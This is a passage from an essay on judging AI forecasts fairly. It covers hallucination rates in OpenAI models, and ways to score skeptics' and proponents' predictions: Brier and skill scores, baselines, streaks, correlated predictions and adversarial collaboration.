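| Counting letters | 80.3% right without reasoning, 99.3% with it, in 2026 | Nearly closed, on five questions |
| Simple "if, then" logic (Modus Tollens) | Larger models near 0% in the 2022 contest, GPT-4 near 100% | Closed in that format |
| Avoiding a familiar phrase (Memo Trap) | GPT-4 below chance | Still open in 2023 |
| River Crossing | Up to 100 pairs solved with a boat for four | Partly a faulty test; a boat for three still hard in 2025 |
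| Long Tower of Hanoi solutions | Two studies found trouble at about eight disks | Still open in 2025 |
| Stating false facts | OpenAI's o3 did worse than o1 | Still open, though rates later fell |

Reasoning helps most when a model can check its own work. A model that spells out "strawberry" letter by letter can recount, and one solving an equation can substitute its answer back in. But a model has no similar way to check the birthday of a little-known chemist. If the date was not in its training data, or appeared there only once, thinking longer will not supply it. Hallucination is therefore a harder test of the proponents' reply than most of the puzzles.

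### Hallucination

Early evidence suggested that larger models might make more false statements. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions, and *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) recounts that larger models were more likely to repeat these misconceptions. Wei and colleagues noted that scores on TruthfulQA began to rise again at still larger sizes. But the test measures whether a model repeats popular errors, while most complaints about today's chatbots concern invented details such as court cases, quotations and dates.

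The score depends heavily on which model counts as the next one. On OpenAI's test of questions about public figures, o3 gave false answers twice as often as o1, and the smaller o4-mini did worse still, at 48%. A proponent who had predicted that o3 would hallucinate less would have been wrong. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims in total, so it makes more correct claims as well as more false ones. It did answer more of the questions correctly than o1, 59% against 47%.

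In OpenAI's September 2025 comparison, a small version of GPT-5 did better than o4-mini on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, most of which OpenAI's earlier models had got wrong.

| SimpleQA result | o4-mini | GPT-5 thinking mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |

The newer model answered slightly fewer questions correctly than the older one, but it gave about two thirds fewer wrong answers because it declined to answer far more often. That is an improvement for anyone who relies on the answers, and the percentage correct alone would not show it.

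OpenAI's researchers argued at the same time that some hallucination follows from how language models learn. They estimated that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only to predict text will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They did not think hallucination was inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. They partly blamed benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know", so that a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty.

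Even a much lower error rate would leave many users with false statements. If a chatbot writes a legal brief with 30 citations and gets each one right 99% of the time, there is a 26% chance that at least one is wrong (1 − 0.99³⁰). This helps explain why developers can report large improvements while lawyers keep filing briefs that cite invented cases. Mustafa Suleyman never said what rate would have counted as "largely eliminated" in his forecast for 2025.

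A fair retest for hallucination would use new questions about facts a model is unlikely to have memorized, and would test both models first without web search and then with it. It would also need two criteria, since a model that refuses every question never states anything false. For example, the new model might have to cut wrong answers by at least half while its share of right answers fell by no more than five percentage points. GPT-5's small version would have passed against o4-mini, because its wrong answers fell by 65% and its right answers by two points. These are OpenAI's own figures, on its own questions, for two small models that are now old. A skeptic could also object that when the newer model did answer, it was still wrong 54% of the time (26 out of 48), compared with 76% for o4-mini.

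## Rules for a track record fair to both sides

A retest can settle a dispute about one model, but judging a forecaster's record over several years involves more choices, and those choices can matter more than the predictions. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for forecasting rapid technological change, has claimed that 86% of his predictions came true. In *Futurist predictions*, the software engineer Dan Luu (2022) graded the list that Kurzweil's admirers cite for that figure and found that 7% had come true. Volunteers graded a different set of Kurzweil's predictions for *Assessing Kurzweil* and rated about 30% as true.

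### Collecting the claims

The first choice is whose predictions to grade. A list drawn from memory contains too many famous mistakes, like Hinton's remark about radiologists, and too many lucky hits. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a way to avoid this in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022). To learn how well thoughtful people predict technology decades ahead, he paid Arb Research, a consultancy, to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. They were famous for their stories rather than for accurate forecasts, so choosing them did not favour people who had been right.

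Arb set aside the fiction and gathered 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, then pulled out every prediction it could find. It published its gradings in a spreadsheet and offered readers $5 for each cell they persuaded it to correct. Karnofsky had a stake in the result because he had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and a very poor record for past futurists would have weakened his case. Readers who distrust him can use the spreadsheet to regrade the predictions.

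Collecting all of a person's predictions also exposes contradictions that admirers or critics could hide by quoting selectively. Heinlein predicted that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold. That impressed Karnofsky until he found another text in which Heinlein predicted that medicine would conquer the common cold, along with cancer and tooth decay.

A scorer could choose the ten skeptics and ten proponents of language models whom newspapers quoted most in 2022, then score the predictions in everything each published over the next three years. Dave Goldblatt's audit of Marcus's newsletter used a fixed body of text, but it covered only one side. Its finding that Marcus was more often right than wrong would be more informative alongside an audit of a proponent using the same models and instructions.

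The scorer should also fix the closing date in advance, because choosing it later would let the scorer favor one side. In September 2026 the evidence was against Marcus's forecast that people would remember 2025 as the year of the "peak bubble" in AI. In early November, Marcus (2026), in *Marcus on AI*, wrote that the markets had fallen by $2.5 trillion in one day and that the bubble "may finally have popped". One bad day doesn't settle whether his forecast was right.

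Some claims will be too vague to grade, and the scorer should report how many. Volunteers in *Assessing Kurzweil* judged slightly more than 10% of his predictions impossible to decide. Luu gave the trend-watcher John Naisbitt no score because his predictions were too vague. Suppose two writers each make 100 predictions. The first makes 50 that can be checked, and 30 of those come true. The second makes 10 that can be checked, and 8 of those come true. The second writer has the better hit rate, 80% against 60%, but gave readers far fewer chances to catch a mistake.

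Graders also need the full wording of each claim. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (Luu, 2026) examines a writer who repeatedly said that language models could not improve much further. One of his failed predictions, according to a list on Reddit, was that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu checked the original post and found that Zitron had predicted OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI did raise the money, but Luu left the prediction out of his own scoring because it was almost bound to come true.

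Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking it to favour right or wrong ones, and then read the posts it linked to. This is quick, but it doesn't show which predictions the list missed. Luu also writes about Zitron with open contempt. His individual gradings are stronger evidence than his overall impression of Zitron's record because they are easy to check.

### Letting models do the grading

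Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, so comparing dozens of people this way would take a lot of work. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer of Sage, an organization that builds forecasting tools, tested whether language models could do part of it. He used one newspaper article by Asimov in which Arb had found 14 predictions. GPT-4o found between 6 and 17, depending on the run. o1, a model trained to reason, was more consistent, finding between 12 and 17.

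In a typical run the model listed 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave seven of them the same mark as Arb. Two of the four it missed were about birth rates, which Spicer suspected the model had not counted as technology. It had probably merged the other two with similar predictions about space. Ten matches from one article are a very small sample. Spicer had also adjusted his instructions several times to bring the model's marks closer to Arb's, so the two would probably agree less on an article he had not used for tuning.

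Extraction is the safer step to automate, because a person can check it by reading the text. Verdicts depend on what evidence the model consults. In the discussion of the Marcus audit that frontpage copied, a reader objected to comparing his claims with AI companies' documents, since a company is unlikely to confirm criticism of itself on its blog. The same problem would arise if a scorer checked proponents' claims against skeptics' newsletters. A fair system would use sources that both sides accept and print the source beside each verdict. People would also regrade a random sample without seeing who made the claims.

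### Skill and the choice of baseline

A forecaster in a desert can say "no rain" every day and nearly always be right, so meteorologists separate accuracy from skill. *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, a guide from the World Meteorological Organization, defines skill as accuracy relative to an unskilled reference forecast. The reference might be random chance, persistence (the assumption that nothing will change) or climatology (the long-run average). CAWCR, an Australian research partnership, explains that the distinction is needed because forecasts may be more accurate simply because the weather is easy to predict.

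The usual measure is

skill = 1 − B / B_ref

where B is the forecaster's average Brier score and B_ref is the baseline's average on the same questions. According to DTC's *Probabilistic Skill Scores*, a guide from an American weather-testing centre, the result runs from minus infinity to 1. A perfect forecaster gets 1, and one who does no better than the baseline gets 0.

Suppose a skeptic gives a 90% chance that chatbots will still invent facts next year, and they do. Her Brier score is 0.01, close to a perfect 0. But if the baseline forecast was 95%, its score is 0.0025, so her skill score is 1 − 0.01/0.0025 = −3, which means she did worse than the baseline. Her skill score would still be −3 after a hundred correct forecasts with these same probabilities.

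A forecaster might try to beat a 95% baseline by saying 99% each time. If 19 of 20 calls come true, her average Brier score is 0.0491 and the baseline's is 0.0475, so her skill score is slightly below zero. She might succeed on a short list with no failed calls, which is another reason to require many forecasts. The scorer should also report the plain difference between the two Brier scores. A forecaster can gain at most 0.0025 on a 95% call that comes true, but up to 0.36 on an event that happens after the baseline gave it 40%. By this measure, Luu's one perfect scorer, Bryan Caplan, gets less credit than his 100% record suggests. Luu attributed that record to betting against other people's bad predictions and making mostly very conservative ones.

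The best baseline is one recorded at the time. Metaculus forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of beating Brundage in January 2025, so if Marcus wins, the crowd's score on that question will be about 0.03, and a forecaster who said 95% then would have a skill score of 0.91. Some recorded baselines are weak. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* has a separate probability for each of Marcus's 2029 forecasts, ranging from 22% to 90% among those listed first, but users had traded only about 600 units of play money on them.

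Older predictions rarely come with a crowd forecast, so Arb's graders rated each prediction's difficulty on a scale from 1 (already generally known) through 3 (speculative but on trend) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). These ratings are useful but subjective. Karnofsky disagreed with a later rescoring that gave one of Clarke's predictions a difficulty of 3, and he admitted that there was no clear benchmark for a good record. Hindsight makes the problem worse, because a prediction that came true can look obvious afterward. Graders could reduce this effect by rating difficulty from documents of the period before learning the outcome.

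### The streak problem

Some forecasts are repeated every year. If an event has a 15% chance of happening in any given year, someone who predicts each year that it won't happen has a 44% chance (0.85⁵) of being right five years in a row, without any insight into the event. At those odds, a skeptic who correctly predicted five years in a row that AGI would not arrive would have only weak evidence in her favour.

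The streak is still some evidence for her view. Suppose she thinks the annual chance of the event is 2% and her opponent thinks it is 15%. Five years without the event have a 90% probability if she is right and 44% if he is, so a scorer should roughly double the odds in favour of her estimate rather than credit her with five separate victories.

People who keep predicting that something will happen soon benefit from the opposite effect. With the same 15% annual chance, someone who says "this year" every year has a 56% chance of being right at least once in five years, and an 80% chance in ten. Readers may then remember the hit and forget the misses. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life every year. By 2016 he expected this by 2029, so in 15 years his date had moved 18 years later. Musk moved his forecast for AGI from 2025 to 2026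 when the first date passed. Luu saw the same habit in Zitron's forecasts that AI progress would stop, which Zitron could reissue with a later date each time they failed.

Scoring every repetition removes most of the advantage of repeating a prediction each year. Suppose the event happens in the fifth year. Someone who gave 80% to "this year" each time has an average Brier score of 0.52, where lower is better. Someone who gave 90% to "not this year" gets 0.17, and someone who gave 15% to "this year" each time gets 0.16. To show insight, a forecaster has to raise her probability as the event approaches. A scorer can test for that by asking for a separate probability for each future year instead of a new prediction each year.

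### Overlapping predictions and confident words

Seventeen predictions may amount to far fewer than seventeen independent tests. Marcus's list for 2025 had three entries saying that models would stay unreliable, hallucinate and make reasoning mistakes, and a chatbot that did one would almost certainly do the others. A proponent who predicts higher scores on six benchmarks has the same problem, since one better training method could raise all six. A common estimate of the effective number of independent predictions is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number made and r is the average correlation between their outcomes. Three predictions with a correlation of 0.8 count as about 1.2, and seventeen with a correlation of 0.3 count as about 3. Nobody knows r exactly, but a scorer can group related predictions beforehand and count each group as one.

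To score forecasts, the scorer has to convert words like "will" and "probably" into probabilities. Zitron wrote that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired". Gemini reached 750 million. Luu read Zitron's words as near certainty, and argued that a person who speaks that strongly should almost never be wrong. The forecast's Brier score, where 0 is best, is 0.98 if his words meant 99% and 0.64 if they meant 80%. Angry writers may exaggerate for effect, but readers who trusted Zitron could not have known how much to discount his words. To be fair, the scorer should fix one conversion table in advance, apply it to both sides, and also report the results with milder probabilities.

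Some researchers would avoid converting words into probabilities. Spicer thought Brier scores were inappropriate for texts without probabilities and used Arb's marks instead, which give two points for a prediction that was clearly right, one for a near miss and none for a clear failure. Karnofsky didn't ask Arb to estimate the writers' confidence, because he cared more about whether they made nonobvious predictions that came true. For old essays, reporting a hit rate at each level of difficulty is probably more honest than reporting a Brier score based on guessed probabilities. But a hit rate treats hedged and confident mistakes alike, so forecasters who want credit for hedging should state probabilities themselves.

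### Eight predictions under three baselines

None of these forecasters stated a probability, so those in the next table are assumptions. "High confidence" is counted as 95%, "will" as 90%, "pretty skeptical" as 85%, "probably" as 70%, and acceptance of an even bet as 75%. The table contains two correct and two incorrect forecasts from each side, so it cannot show which side forecasts better. Tomás B., who took one of Barnett and Besiroglu's bets, is listed with the proponents because he bet on faster progress.

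| Side | Prediction | Assumed probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | Marcus: no AGI in 2025 | 95% | Right | 0.0025 |
| Skeptic | Marcus: no humanoid robot like Rosie in 2025 | 95% | Right | 0.0025 |
| Skeptic | Chollet: no language model at 80% on ARC by mid-2025 | 85% | Wrong, if o3 counts | 0.72 |
| Skeptic | Vitor: no image generator draws the five scenes well enough by June 2025 | 75% | Wrong | 0.56 |
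| Proponent | Musk: AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 | 70% | Wrong | 0.49 |
| Proponent | Suleyman: hallucinations largely eliminated by 2025 | 90% | Wrong | 0.81 |
| Proponent | Alexander: an image generator passes by June 2025 | 75% | Right | 0.06 |
| Proponent | Tomás B.: at least two of seven milestones by 2026 | 75% | Right | 0.06 |

The skeptics average 0.32 and the proponents 0.36. Whether those scores are good depends on which of three baselines they are compared with. The first gives every advance a 10% chance, on the assumption that little will change. The second gives everything 50%. The third uses the probabilities an informed person might have given at the time: 3% to AGI, 1% to the robot, 10% to the end of hallucinations, 25% to the ARC score, 70% to the pictures and 50% to the milestones. These figures are also assumptions.

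| Baseline | Skeptics' skill score | Proponents' skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Little will change (10% for every advance) | +0.21 | +0.13 |
| Coin toss (50% for everything) | −0.29 | −0.43 |
| Informed person | −0.97 | −3.06 |

Both groups beat the first baseline but lose to the coin toss and the informed person. The coin toss does well partly because half of the chosen predictions came true. If o3 is ruled not to be a language model in Chollet's sense, his prediction scores 0.02, and the skeptics beat the coin toss with a skill score of +0.41. The proponents' poor result against the informed person depends heavily on the 50% she gave the milestones. If she had given them 25%, the proponents' score would be −1.15. A published record should therefore include the baseline's probability for every question, so that readers can substitute their own.

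### Getting better predictions

Scoring old essays will always involve guesses like these, but the two sides can agree on better questions now. A question is useful if its answer would change both sides' minds. To check this, each side can state how likely it would consider the large claim under each possible answer.

Suppose the large claim is that language models will lead to general intelligence by 2035, and the question is whether an AI will finish ten newly released video games as fast as a typical player by the end of 2028. A skeptic gives the large claim a 10% chance now, and says she would raise it to 35% after a yes and lower it to 5% after a no. To be consistent, she must give a yes about a 17% chance, because 0.17 × 35% + 0.83 × 5% ≈ 10%. A proponent who starts at 70%, and would move to 80% after a yes or 45% after a no, must give a yes about a 71% chance. The two disagree strongly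 about the question, and either answer would change both their estimates of the large claim. If the skeptic would stay at 10% either way, they should look for another question.

Opponents can also run a test together, which psychologists call adversarial collaboration. Before the test, both sides sign a short statement of what they will conclude from a high, middling or low score. Each side writes half of the problems, and the judges report the scores for the two halves separately. If a model solves 85% of the proponent's problems and 40% of the skeptic's, the difference shows what they disagree about better than the average does. Each side can nominate one judge, and those two can choose a third. The judges should grade human answers mixed in with the model's, without knowing which are which. That would have removed the doubt about Caplan's grading of his own exams.

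The scaling dispute especially needs conditional forecasts, which count only if a stated condition holds. A skeptic might predict that if a company releases a model with ten times the training computation of its predecessor and no new training method, the model will fix less than a quarter of its predecessor's errors on fresh problems. If nobody releases such a model, neither side gets credit. A proponent might predict a benchmark score on condition that no leading company pauses training for more than three months, so that a political surprise wouldn't count as a mistake about the technology. A neutral judge should rule on the condition before seeing the result, because a losing forecaster has a reason to argue that the condition failed.

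### The objection that scoring rewards trivia

Critics can object that these rules reward people for answering small questions well. A forecaster who predicts benchmark scores well may have nothing useful to say about intelligence, and a philosopher who is right about meaning may never make a forecast. Karnofsky graded Asimov's predictions about technology, but a different test might have measured whether Asimov understood why it would develop that way.

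The skill score addresses part of the complaint, since forecasters earn nothing for easy questions. But a forecaster can still specialize in obscure questions on which the crowd is careless. Scorers can limit this by having everyone answer the same questions, and by choosing questions whose answers both sides have already said would change their minds.

The claim that language models don't understand what they write is harder to score. If a claim has no consequences for what models do, a scorer should list it as outside the record, not as a failure. Bender and Koller's thesis about form and meaning belongs there. But its defenders then can't cite a chatbot's mistakes as evidence for it, just as proponents of language models can't cite exam results against it. A defender who does want to cite mistakes is treating the claim as a prediction about behaviour. She can then say which mistakes she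 expects in future models and by when, and the scorer can grade that.

A record of outcomes also doesn't show how good people's reasons were. Luu pointed out that someone could make the same wrong predictions for sensible reasons, while another person could be right every time by luck. He judged Zitron's arguments separately and found them poor as well. Zitron had argued that Meta was dying, partly based on an outside estimate that Facebook was losing users, while Meta's revenue grew by 22% in both 2024 and 2025. When forecasters publish their reasons along with their numbers, as Steinhardt did for the mathematics benchmarks, readers can check both.
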